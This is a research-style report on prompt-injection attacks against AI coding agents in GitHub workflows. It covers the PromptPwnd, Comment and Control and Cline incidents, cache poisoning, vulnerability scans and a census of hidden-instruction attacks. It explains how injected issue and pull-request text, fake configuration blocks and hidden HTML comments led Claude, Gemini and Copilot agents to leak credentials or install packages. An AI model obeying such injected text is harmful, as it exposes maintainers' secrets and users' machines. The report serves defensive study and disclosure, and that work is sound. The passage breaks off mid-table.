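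An independent survey also suggests that many developers approve actions without reading the requests closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges.

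People who review code carefully do not necessarily review an agent's actions with the same care. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers most often approved connections to the internet, outside services or other tools without close review (36%), and least often did so for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%). An attacker who wants to steal a secret needs the agent to read it and then send it somewhere, so a developer who closely reviews the request to read it can still prevent the theft.

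Wu and colleagues found that 70% of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Both surveys rely on developers' own reports, and neither sample represents all developers.

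Two smaller pieces of evidence show people approving actions they should have refused. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's authority. In *Invisible Ink Threats* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, three non-experts approved between 68.5% and 77.1% of the malicious operations they were asked about. Three people are too few for a general estimate, but the study gives a plausible reason for the approvals: the harmful steps resembled ordinary parts of the task.

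Many interactive users no longer check each action. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. In August 2026, the company began making "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, a separate model checks actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded what users had authorised. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to auto mode could reduce safety for someone who reviews every action carefully.

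The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic designed it this way so that hostile text in those sources could not influence the check directly. The model uses the user's messages as evidence of what the user authorised. If a workflow pastes an issue into the prompt, an outsider may have written part of the user's message, and the check could mistake the outsider's instructions for the user's wishes.

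## What have such attacks achieved against real projects and products?

Researchers have used issues and pull requests to make agents from Google, Anthropic and GitHub publish the credentials they were using. These demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but not that anyone has been harmed by them. In February 2026, however, about 4,000 downloads of the coding agent Cline contained a change that its maintainers had not made. Someone had obtained a token for publishing Cline, probably through the project's triage agent.

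### PromptPwnd

In December 2025, the security company Aikido gave the name PromptPwnd to a weakness it had found in GitHub and GitLab workflows. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes what Wang and colleagues later called the prompt-to-agent path, in workflows whose agents held valuable credentials.

Aikido's most detailed example was the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The project used run-gemini-cli to triage issues. Its workflow stored each issue's title and body in environment variables before inserting them into the prompt. Using environment variables guards against script injection but not prompt injection.

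The maintainers had limited the agent's shell to four commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues, so an attacker couldn't make it run any program they liked. But the agent had access to the Gemini key, a Google Cloud access token and a repository token that could write to issues and pull requests. An attacker could have published these credentials using only the command for editing an issue.

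Daelman's test issue contained a complaint about a login button, followed by a block of text presented as an additional instruction from GEMINI.md, the project's agent configuration file. Gemini treated the block as genuine and replaced the issue's text with the Gemini key and the repository token. On a public repository, any visitor could have copied them.

Aikido ran this test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials and did not access any valid Google tokens. It reported the problem through Google's reward programme for vulnerabilities in open-source software, and Google fixed it within four days.

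Aikido, which sells a scanner that looks for such weaknesses, also says that this one affects at least five Fortune 500 companies. Daelman does not name the companies, so readers can't check the number. He adds that only some of the workflows Aikido found have confirmed exploit paths, and that an attacker would need a collaborator's permissions to exploit some of them. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the five companies an outsider could have attacked.

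CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* reported that the vulnerability affects most major commercial AI coding tools, but a project's exposure depends heavily on its settings. By default, Anthropic's claude-code-action and OpenAI's codex-action do not run for people without write access, though maintainers can turn this check off. Daelman reports that with the check off in claude-code-action, an attacker could "almost always" obtain a privileged repository token, even if Claude fetched the hostile text with a tool, but he does not say how many attempts this is based on. In codex-action, maintainers would also have to weaken a second default, which removes the agent's administrator rights on the runner.

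### Comment and Control

Aikido claims it was the first to identify and disclose this type of vulnerability. But the security researcher Aonan Guan had privately reported a similar attack to Anthropic in October 2025. He published it in April 2026, after working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test the same approach on Google and GitHub products.

*Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026) takes its name from "command and control", the system through which an attacker sends orders to hacked computers and collects stolen data. In these attacks, the attacker wrote instructions in a GitHub pull request or issue and could read the stolen credentials in what the agent posted on GitHub, without needing a server.

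The first target was Claude Code Security Review, an agentic action from Anthropic that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. The action inserted the pull request's title directly into Claude's prompt. It also started Claude without restricting its tools and passed it all of the run's environment variables, including credentials.

Guan first wrote a pull request title that led Claude to run a harmless command and report the result as a "security finding". Lyons reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (2026) that Anthropic then asked whether the technique could expose more sensitive data. Guan changed the title, and the action posted Anthropic's API key and the repository token in a comment on the pull request. The credentials also appeared in the run's log, which maintainers seldom read. Lyons adds that an attacker could then restore an innocent title, close the pull request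 and delete the agent's comment.

Anthropic rated the vulnerability 9.4 out of 10, or "critical", on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In November 2025, it paid Guan a $100 bug bounty for reporting the flaw. Anthropic blocked the particular command Guan had used to read the credentials. It also warned in the documentation that the action is not hardened against prompt injection and should be used only to review trusted pull requests.

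Guan argues that blocking one command is not enough, because an attacker can read the same data in other ways. This is plausible, since Claude kept its shell and its credentials, but SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* notes that he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

An outsider could not have attacked every project that used this action, because an ordinary `pull_request` run on a contribution from a fork doesn't have the key needed to start Claude. Guan says some workflows do give forks access to secrets, for example through `pull_request_target`, but doesn't estimate how many.

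The attack on Google's Gemini CLI Action used issues, which avoid this restriction. The action put an issue's title, body and comments into the prompt, with a section for additional content near the end. The researchers wrote a comment that imitated another section of the prompt. They labelled this section as trusted and claimed in it that the environment was safe and that Gemini could share its key. Gemini posted the key in a public comment.

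Google paid $1,337 for the report. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's fix added warnings to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the task, but left the agent's tools unchanged. An attacker who finds wording that gets past the warnings can therefore do as much as before.

To attack GitHub's Copilot agent, Guan needed a maintainer to assign his issue to the agent. He hid his instructions in an HTML comment, and they reached the agent even though, according to adnanthekhan, GitHub's documentation says the agent ignores such comments. Copilot leaked credentials despite the protections GitHub had built into the environment where it runs.

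GitHub initially closed Guan's report, saying the problem was already known and that it could not reproduce the attack. It reopened the report after he supplied evidence from Copilot's code, and paid him $500 in March 2026. GitHub called the weakness a known "architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict the exposure further.

None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier that administrators and security tools use to track a vulnerability. Guan told Lyons that some users had set their workflows to use a specific, vulnerable version. They would keep running it after the vendor released a fix, and without an advisory they might never learn that it was vulnerable. The companies did not answer Lyons's questions.

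### Clinejection: from an issue title to the release credentials

The most serious case began with a workflow in the repository of Cline, which has more than five million installations. Cline's maintainers used Anthropic's claude-code-action to triage issues, so the agent under attack was Claude. Isbarov and colleagues tested a different workflow, which runs Cline itself.

The maintainers added the triage workflow on 21 December 2025. It started Claude whenever someone opened an issue. They had turned off the action's check for write access so that it would respond to everyone. The prompt contained the issue's title. Claude could use a shell, read and write files, and search the web.

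The maintainers had restricted the workflow's repository token so that it could read the code and write to issues but not push changes. The only secret Claude could access directly was the Anthropic API key. An outsider who took over the agent therefore seemed able to steal that key or interfere with issues, but not to publish a new version of Cline.

adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explained how an attacker could do exactly that. The attacker would open an issue with a title that resembled a tool's error message and told the reader to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address appeared to belong to Cline's own repository. According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), this works because GitHub makes a commit in someone's fork accessible through the original project's address, even after that person deletes the fork.

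When Claude installed the package, npm, the standard installer for JavaScript packages, would automatically run a script chosen by the package's author. Claude would see only its own installation command and have no chance to inspect the script. adnanthekhan tried this on a copy of Cline's repository using his own API key. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made.

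At this point, the attacker could run any program on the machine that handled triage. The publishing tokens were in a different workflow on a different machine, but GitHub's build cache connected the two workflows.

### How the cache linked triage to publishing

A build cache stores files from one workflow run for use in later ones. Projects often cache the packages their software depends on so that they don't have to download them every time. Each set of stored files is labeled with a key. Cline's nightly release workflow calculated a key from its list of package versions and used any cached files with a matching key.

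Any workflow that runs on the default branch can write to a shared cache, even if its workflow file never mentions caching. The triage workflow could therefore put files where the release workflow would look for them, despite the restrictions on the repository token.

GitHub does not allow a workflow to overwrite files already cached under a key, and Claude's token did not have permission to delete them. But GitHub deletes the least recently used files when a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the legitimate packages, then store altered packages under the same keys.

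Until 20 November 2025, GitHub made these deletions only once every 24 hours. It then began deleting files as soon as a cache exceeded the limit, so an attacker could replace the packages within minutes, during a single run. By then, adnanthekhan had released Cacheract, a tool that automates the process to demonstrate the weakness.

Cline's nightly release workflow ran at about 2 a.m. UTC. If it loaded the altered packages, the attacker's code would run with access to the tokens for publishing Cline on the npm registry and on two marketplaces for code editor extensions, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX.

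The workflow for Cline's main releases did not use the cache, but an attacker with the nightly tokens could publish main releases too. The two marketplaces link a token to a publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for nightly and main releases. On npm, the token applied to a package, and Cline published both kinds of release in the same package. Opening one issue could therefore lead to a malicious update for every user who installed updates automatically.

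### From the first report to the unauthorised release

adnanthekhan reported the vulnerability on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach Cline several more times before he published it. The table also includes events that became public only later. All of the dates are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | adnanthekhan reports the vulnerability through GitHub's private reporting system and by email |
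| 8 January | He emails one of Cline's developers and gets no reply |
| 18 January | He sends Cline's chief executive a message on X and gets no reply |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue with a prompt injection in its title in Cline's repository |
| 31 January to 3 February | Several nightly release runs fail in an unusual way |
| 7 February | adnanthekhan emails Cline again and receives only a ticket number |
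| 9 February | He publishes his findings, and Cline removes the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells him that they have working npm and OpenVSX tokens for Cline, and he passes this on |
| 11 February | Cline tells him that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February, 11:26 | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm |
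| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline publishes a corrected version |

*Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), explains that an old npm token remained active because the team deleted the wrong one while replacing its credentials. The team checked npm's page for managing an organisation's tokens, which showed no active tokens but did not include the exposed one. Cline later told adnanthekhan that it should have investigated his warning more carefully.

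Version 2.3.0 contained the same program as the previous release, but its package settings had a new command that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands and browse the web. The release was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes the company grith.ai's estimate of 4,000 downloads. Fewer computers may have been affected than the title suggests, since one computer can download a package more than once.

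Cline audited its other releases and found no unauthorised versions. Rizwan calls the OpenClaw installation harmless, and the official advisory rates the incident as low severity. Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, is more cautious and quotes the researcher Yuval Zacharia, who points out that an attacker able to send prompts to an installed agent could use it to control the computer. There is no evidence that anyone did so here.

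*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) objects to the low rating because a stranger had gained the ability to publish Cline. Bargury's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), which records the investigation behind that article, rates the vulnerability as high severity and its actual effect as low. Separate ratings fit the facts better than a single one, because the person who published version 2.3.0 could just as easily have included a program that stole passwords.

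### How the attacker got the token

Several accounts state as fact that the attacker stole the npm token through the triage agent. Snyk writes that an unknown actor exploited the vulnerability eight days after adnanthekhan published it. The actor used the token that day, but Cline had removed the triage workflow on 9 February, so any theft through it must have happened earlier.

Rizwan confirms that someone used the exposed token on 17 February. He describes how an attacker could have obtained it through the cache, but does not say that Cline found records of the theft. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, citing the official advisory, says only that an unauthorised party gained access to a publishing token.

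The strongest evidence for the triage route comes from Bargury, who searched GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and recovered a deleted issue from Cline's repository. An account called "glthub-actions", with a lowercase "L" in place of the "i" in "github", had opened the issue on 28 January, twelve days before adnanthekhan published his findings. The issue's title contained an instruction to install a package from the account's fork, and the package would have downloaded and run another script. About five minutes after opening the issue, the account closed it and changed the title to "user error".

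The title closely resembled the ones adnanthekhan had used in his tests. He had tested the attack on a copy of Cline's repository that was public at the time, so anyone following his activity on GitHub could have seen it. He told Bargury that the account was not his. Bargury concludes that the account's owner probably found the attack through these tests, while Cline was still ignoring the private reports.

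The nightly releases began failing three days later. adnanthekhan found that a clean-up step had failed without producing any output, which is rare normally but can happen when Cacheract does not install itself correctly. He considers the triage agent the most obvious way in, but says the evidence is inconclusive. The anonymous message of 10 February also fits this explanation, since the sender claimed to have the kinds of token the nightly workflows used.

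The evidence for this sequence is incomplete. Bargury could not recover the script that the package would have downloaded, and nobody has published a log showing that Claude installed the package or that the altered cache sent out the token. Different people may also have taken the token and published version 2.3.0. Bargury's article attributes both acts to the owner of "glthub-actions" with high confidence, but his transcript from the day before leaves open whether someone else had obtained the stolen tokens.

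The public evidence therefore makes theft through the triage agent likely but does not prove it. It does show that someone attempted a prompt injection against Cline's real repository before the vulnerability was public, and that someone later used a token the vulnerability had put at risk. Bargury thinks the attacker was a security researcher hunting for bounties, because the release was harmless and the same account had tested a different attack on a repository that the company New Relic had set up for bounty hunters. This is an inference about motive, and nobody has publicly identified the account's owner.

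### Who is responsible

Most of what went wrong in Cline's case came from the maintainers' configuration. They turned off a check that would have kept outsiders from starting Claude, and they gave Claude a shell. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the vulnerability to this misconfiguration, and Cline largely accepts the blame. Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

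Triage required letting outsiders start the agent, but the agent did not need a shell, because it could sort bug reports without installing packages. After the incident, Cline removed its AI triage workflows and decided that any future ones would have read-only access and no shell. It also stopped using the cache in workflows with publishing credentials and replaced its permanent npm tokens with temporary credentials for each release.

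GitHub's design also contributed, because its cache let a workflow with few permissions supply files to one that could publish software. A maintainer could not have seen this by reading the triage workflow's permissions. adnanthekhan calls the shared cache an "often misunderstood property" of GitHub Actions.

Maintainers' configuration is a weaker explanation for the attack on Claude Code Security Review. As supplied, Anthropic's action put the pull request title into the prompt and started Claude with unrestricted tools. Anthropic says the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" and that maintainers should approve outside contributions before it runs. But a project has the most reason to want a security review when it does not yet trust the contributor.

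Vendors have made similar mistakes in their own projects. The triage workflow that Aikido exploited was in Google's repository. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their makers' own repositories. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that the vendors gave users similar default configurations, so users could have the same weaknesses. Microsoft also found that Anthropic's claude-code-action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted content. If the companies that build these agents struggle to configure them safely, other maintainers probably will too.

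A third explanation is that the models themselves are at fault. CyberScoop reports Daelman's view that the weakness comes from the basic design of most AI models, and David C argues much the same. This helps explain why Claude would follow instructions in an issue's title, but not why it had a shell or why the files it could write ended up in a release. Guan blames the decision to give an agent powerful tools and secrets in the same environment where it reads strangers' text. GitHub's "architectural limitation" also refers to how Copilot's environment exposes credentials, not to a limit of the model.

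The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists Anthropic among the alleged developers of the systems in the Cline incident. It lists Cline both among those who deployed the systems and among the victims.

How a vendor classifies a weakness affects whether users hear about it. After the Black Hat researchers reported their attack on Claude Code, Anthropic released several patches and then assigned a CVE. The flaw had let data leave through a website that Claude Code was allowed to contact without asking. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* also lists a CVE for Gemini CLI, where a crafted settings file could run commands before the program had isolated itself from the rest of the machine. Each CVE covers a specific fault that a new version corrects. The attacks Guan published in April depended on combining untrusted text, tools and secrets,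 and maintainers who rely on CVE alerts would have received no warning about them.

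## How many workflows are exposed, and how often does anyone attack them?

Tens of thousands of workflow files on GitHub refer to an agentic action, but researchers have found an exploitable path in only a few hundred workflows. Known attacks on these agents are even rarer. The counts of exploitable workflows and known attacks both have large gaps, and the main census of attacks would have missed the one on Cline.

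In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub for workflow files that refer to the three best-known agentic actions. They found about 30,300 for claude-code-action, 2,200 for codex-action and 1,600 for run-gemini-cli. These counts measure adoption but don't show how many projects an outsider could attack, because a file may belong to an abandoned project or may start the agent only when a maintainer asks.

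Estimating exposure requires working out who can start each workflow, which text reaches the model and what happens to its answer. Wang and colleagues wrote a program called TaintAWI to do this and ran it on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories.

### How the scanner follows an outsider's text

TaintAWI reads workflow files without running them. It works in five steps:

1. It looks up what each action does with text: which inputs become part of a prompt, which outputs contain the model's words, and which settings restrict who can start the action. The researchers had a language model extract this information from the files and documentation of 1,033 actions. When they checked 100 of the records by hand, they agreed with 95.9% of the entries.
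2. It converts each workflow file into a structured list of triggers, jobs and steps.
3. It builds a graph of the ways data can move between them, for example through an environment variable, the output of a job or a short script.
4. It follows every value that an outsider can write through the graph, looking for prompt-to-agent and prompt-to-script paths.
5. It discards the paths that an outsider can't use, for instance because only maintainers can start the workflow.

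After the fourth step, the program had 881 workflows with a path from an outsider's text to a prompt or a later script. The fifth step removed 362, leaving 519. The researchers reviewed these by hand, judged 496 exploitable and dismissed 23 as false alarms. Of the 496, 343 were new, and 153 had already been reported by other people but were still unfixed.

### What the 496 cases contain

In 393 of these cases (79.2%), the workflow doesn't run an agent but calls `ai-inference`, a GitHub action that sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer. The model has no tools, so the only danger comes from what a later script does with its answer. This is why 84.5% of the cases contain a prompt-to-script path, while only 103 (20.8%) contain a prompt-to-agent path. Some contain both.

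The table below combines the adoption counts with the results of the scan. It also includes `claude-code-base-action`, a separate action from Anthropic. Each percentage is the number of exploitable cases divided by the number of workflows that Wang and colleagues found for that action.

| Action | Files in September 2026 | Workflows found for the scan | Judged exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
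| `claude-code-action` | About 30,300 | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| `codex-action` | About 2,200 | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| `claude-code-base-action` | Not counted | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| `run-gemini-cli` | About 1,600 | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| `ai-inference` | Not counted | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

Wang and colleagues counted earlier, but they also left out forks and included only workflows that call the action directly. The two searches may therefore have counted different things, so the gap between the first two columns of numbers does not measure growth.

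The shares differ greatly between actions. They are lowest for claude-code-action and codex-action, which check for write access by default. The other three actions have no such check of their own. The overall figure of 3.7% (496 of 13,392) does not show this difference. It also covers a broad collection of workflows, since 301 of the 1,033 actions turned out not to use a language model.

The figure for claude-code-action may be too low, because TaintAWI looks for outside text that the workflow file passes into a prompt. As Microsoft explains, claude-code-action itself fetches the text of an issue or pull request and builds the prompt from it. A workflow can therefore give Claude a stranger's words even if the workflow file doesn't reference them. TaintAWI's list of sources also omits files in a pull request, so it would not report a contributor's malicious CLAUDE.md.

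Manual reviewers judged a workflow "exploitable" if an outsider could start it and the outsider's text could reach a sensitive operation. They did not estimate how often the model would follow instructions in that text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some paths may be hard to exploit in practice, for example because a secret is missing or the workflow fails when it runs.

The possible damage also varies. In 391 of the cases, the affected operation changes something on GitHub, such as a label, a comment or an issue. In 307, the path leads to a shell command or a tool call, but the command may only attach a label, as in the Codex example. Only four cases involve sending data over the network, although an attacker can also steal data through a public comment.

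Many of the affected repositories may not be in use. The researchers gave priority to 187 of the 343 new cases, whose repositories had at least one star (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) or had completed a workflow run successfully, which suggests that the other 156 had neither. They received 26 responses from maintainers, who accepted the report or fixed the workflow in 24 cases. This supports the researchers' judgement in those 24 cases, which include workflows from OpenAI and the software security organisation OWASP, but it is little evidence about the cases where maintainers did not answer.

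The scan also missed some vulnerable workflows. Wang and colleagues ran four other scanners on the same files. They checked a sample of 400 reports that TaintAWI had not made, 100 from each scanner, and found 13 real vulnerabilities. The four scanners made roughly 5,800 such reports in total, counting overlaps more than once. If the same proportion held for all of them, TaintAWI would have missed fewer than 190 vulnerabilities that another scanner caught. The sample would not include vulnerabilities that all five scanners missed.

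### How much copied templates explain

Of the 519 reports, 93 (18%) are for vulnerable workflows copied from GitHub's old `summary.yml` template. All 93 use ai-inference, so they account for up to 24% of the exploitable cases that involve that action.

The template may explain more cases than this. The corrected version still contains a prompt-to-script path, so the scanner could have reported copies of it too. Wang and colleagues do not say how many of those it reported. Maintainers may also have changed the template so much that their versions no longer counted as copies. Still, the published figures leave about 300 ai-inference cases without a known common source.

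The researchers also found more than 100 workflows that copied Google's scheduled triage example or closely resembled it. Most of these can't be among the 496 cases, because only 31 of those use run-gemini-cli. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A mistake in an official example matters because the copies in other people's repositories stayed the same when GitHub and Google corrected their own files.

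### A census of hidden instructions

A workflow can be vulnerable without anyone having tried to attack it, so Nakibly and Babo looked for real attempts. They collected the title and body of every public issue and pull request created on GitHub between 1 June and 30 September 2026, about 95 million. They added roughly 47.6 million items from GH Archive, which go back to August 2025 and include comments. Bargury had also used GH Archive in the Cline investigation.

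A first search for typical injection phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, produced 123 candidates from one month of GitHub text after some filtering. Of these, 116 were false alarms. Many came from ordinary English or from people discussing prompt injection, a common subject on GitHub.

The researchers therefore searched issues, pull requests and comments for text hidden in HTML comments rather than for particular wording. After they removed the routine markers that bots leave, about 4.9 million of the 142.7 million items still contained hidden text.

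One language model screened this text for instructions to an AI, and a stronger one checked the results and kept 13,141 items. In 7,890 of these, all the hidden text came from a template that GitHub copies into every new issue or pull request in the project. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 individually and kept 2,281, from 435 repositories.

The second model labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but when the researchers reviewed the items manually, they agreed with only 32 of those labels. They also found 11 attacks that the model had put in a different category. Relying on the model's count would have overstated the number of attacks more than twentyfold.

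The 2,281 findings fall into four groups:

- **First-party orchestration** (1,519 findings): A project leaves notes for its own agents, for example to show which agent is working on an issue.
- **Content override** (374 findings): The text steers what an agent writes. A common example asks an AI reviewer to write its comments in Japanese.
- **Defensive text** (345 findings): A project restricts other people's agents or asks them to identify themselves. Some pull request templates tell agents not to edit a section that a person is supposed to write.
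- **Attacks** (43 findings): The text tries to make someone else's agent act against that person's or project's interests.

### The 43 attacks

Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues and four in pull requests. The attackers tried to steal an agent's secrets in 19 attacks, use the agent for some other task in 16, and falsify its decision in eight.

One of the most elaborate attempts was an issue in the Gemini CLI repository in July 2026. It looked like a bug report about API keys that contain special characters, but a hidden comment told the project's agent for finding duplicate issues to enter an invented "maintenance verification mode". The agent was supposed to use its shell to store an encoded copy of the repository token under a name that resembled its normal output. GitHub's automatic masking of secrets would not have recognised the encoded token, so the token would have become public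 if a later step had printed or posted that value.

Another attacker targeted the Codex issue labeller with a fake update to its instructions, which included a command to contact an outside server. In Microsoft's agent-framework repository, someone used a hidden note to tell the triage agent that the issue had already been reviewed and to order the agent to let it through.

Attackers don't always need to write to GitHub themselves. The owner of a small game bot on the chat service Discord set up the bot to file users' feature requests as GitHub issues, which a coding agent then implemented. One request for a new command included a hidden instruction to give the requester a million points whenever anyone used the command, and to keep this secret during review.

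One account made 11 of the 43 attacks by opening the same issue in 11 of its own repositories. The issue instructed any agent working on it to first star all of the account's repositories and follow the account. Of the other 32 attacks, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project was running, usually for triage, and 19 were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine attackers named the agent's real tools or output fields, so they had probably read the workflow file.

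Nakibly and Babo estimate about one attack in 3.3 million items. That rate doesn't measure the risk to a project that runs an agent, because most issues and pull requests probably belong to projects without one. The Gemini CLI repository received four of the attacks between March and August 2026, agent-framework received three and Codex two. Maintainers of a well-known project with a public triage agent should therefore expect attempts, even though the average project may never see one.

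The researchers did not establish whether any attacks succeeded against the live agents. When they replayed the attacks offline, only one of five models carried out any instructions. They could not always tell criminals from security researchers. They excluded 11 harmless attempts that were declared as tests, but kept six attempts to send data to services that security researchers often use to prove an attack works, because those services can also receive real secrets. Among the attacking accounts that still existed, the median age at the time of the attack was 2.8 years, so most were not throwaway accounts.

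As of 10 November 2026, the attacked projects had left 34 of the 43 attacks online with their hidden instructions intact. Closing an issue does not delete its contents, so an agent that later searches old issues for duplicates could still read those instructions.

### How someone could forge a project's own markers

The notes that projects leave for their own agents give attackers another opportunity. In the aidevops project, several agents share the work on issues. Before starting on an issue, an agent claims it by posting a hidden comment with a random number, its name and the time. It then waits eight seconds and rereads the discussion, and the agent with the earliest claim gets the task.

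Such a marker is plain text in a public discussion, so anyone can read its format in the comment's source and post their own. If the program that reads the markers checks only the format, an outsider could claim an issue and keep the agents from working on it.

Forging other markers could do more damage. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that record an approval, a skipped check or a change's readiness to be merged. GitHub records the author of every comment, so a program can reject a forged approval by checking who posted it. The researchers did not examine whether the projects' programs do this. They saw no attack that copied a project's real marker. The closest was the false note in agent-framework, which used a format its author had invented.

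This use of hidden text is growing quickly. From June to September 2026, orchestration markers rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests, and the number of projects using them rose from 11 to 69. The number of attacks showed no clear trend over those four months.

### Attacks that the census could not find

The census covers only hidden text, so it would have missed the visible instructions in the Cline issue's title and in Guan's pull request titles. Nobody has counted visible-text attacks on this scale, though they include the most damaging known incident in this field, the Cline attack.

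Nakibly and Babo's count of 43 attacks is a minimum. They also left out commit messages, source code and agent configuration files, and their coverage of comments is thin because GH Archive now records only a fraction of GitHub's activity. In August 2026, it contained roughly 2% as many issues as the researchers had collected themselves.

Microsoft reports seeing prompt injection attempts in public repositories that use agents from several vendors, but gives no count. One attempt used a hidden HTML comment. Another took place in a fork of a large documentation project, where an agent responded to every new issue and could search the files, read them and open a pull request.

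The attacker's issue there asked for "diagnostic telemetry" and listed steps for the agent to take. The agent found the right page, added an invisible image tag and proposed the change in a pull request. If someone had merged it and published the page, the tag would have run code in visitors' browsers and sent their session tokens to the attacker. Microsoft thinks the attacker was using the fork to find out which texts work before trying them elsewhere. A real agent did follow an outsider's instructions, but probably in a repository the attacker had chosen for practice.

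### Campaigns that did not depend on a model

Larger recent campaigns against GitHub workflows have mostly used older methods. On 1 September 2026, someone posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes. Radware, the security company where Nakibly and Babo work, discovered the campaign, and The Register reported on it on 29 October. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises that report.

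Each post contained a shell command in an HTML comment, much like the hidden instructions in the census. But the attacker relied on script injection, so no model had to read the command. Radware found evidence that the command ran in two cases, but could not tell whether the attacker had changed any code.

This one campaign's malicious posts, all made in less than a day, were almost twice as numerous as the attacks on agents that Nakibly and Babo found in more than a year of data. They excluded from their count 30 hidden shell commands aimed at workflows without an agent. Some of these may have come from the September campaign, but Nakibly and Babo do not say so.

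The HackerBot-Claw campaign can also give a misleading impression, because several companies describe the attacking program as autonomous or powered by AI. The campaign included some prompt injection against Claude. *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* (Genkin, 2026) lists the weaknesses the program exploited: unsafe use of `pull_request_target`, unchecked input, scripts assembled from outside text, and repository tokens with too many permissions. None of these requires the victim to run an AI agent.

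According to an Openwall advisory of 1 March 2026, the campaign compromised several prominent open-source projects. StepSecurity describes the campaign's attack on a project called Akri as the simplest. The attacker added a line to one of Akri's scripts in a pull request, and the line downloaded and ran another program. The attacker used a "pwn request" against a different project.

According to Datadog Security Labs, HackerBot-Claw ran its own code in more than half of the repositories it targeted. Datadog also found that 38% of organisations had at least one workflow with an older weakness, either exposure to script injection or a dangerous trigger. That percentage can't be compared directly with the 3.7% from Wang and colleagues, because an organisation may have hundreds of workflows and is counted if just one is vulnerable.

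Stolen credentials allow attacks on a much larger scale. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes a campaign that began on 10 November 2026, in which an attacker used 4,837 compromised accounts to open test pull requests in 61,764 repositories. The attacker's program ran in more than 1,800 of them and sent out workflow secrets and cloud credentials. The credentials it collected included tokens for OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Copilot. The stolen accounts already had write access, so the attacker was not an outsider in the sense used for prompt injection.

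## When does the model follow the injected text?

In published tests, newer models usually ignored instructions in an issue or a pull request description, but many followed similar instructions in an agent configuration file. The wording of the attack, the agent's task and the number of attempts also affected the results, so a model that resists one attack may follow another with the same aim.

### Attacks on live workflows

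Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, a program that attacks real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories. For each run, GitInject creates a public repository, adds the workflow and the secrets it needs, and opens a pull request or issue that contains the attack. GitHub then starts the workflow as it would for any other project. When the run ends, GitInject checks the outcome and deletes the repository.

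The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. The attacks tried to steal credentials, list the owner's private repositories, make a reviewer overlook a flaw, or run up the owner's bill. The researchers tested 23 combinations of attack and workflow, running each one five times with each model they tested. Of the 23, 15 succeeded with at least one model.

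Most successful attacks leave evidence on GitHub, such as a comment containing a token. GitInject checks for that evidence directly instead of using a model, which the attack text might also mislead. An attack that makes a review omit a flaw leaves no such evidence, so Gemini 3.1 Pro judged those reviews against written criteria, and the researchers checked every verdict themselves.

The table shows how many attacks succeeded against each model. It leaves out the attack on the owner's bill and the tests of Cline's workflow.

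| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Agent configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
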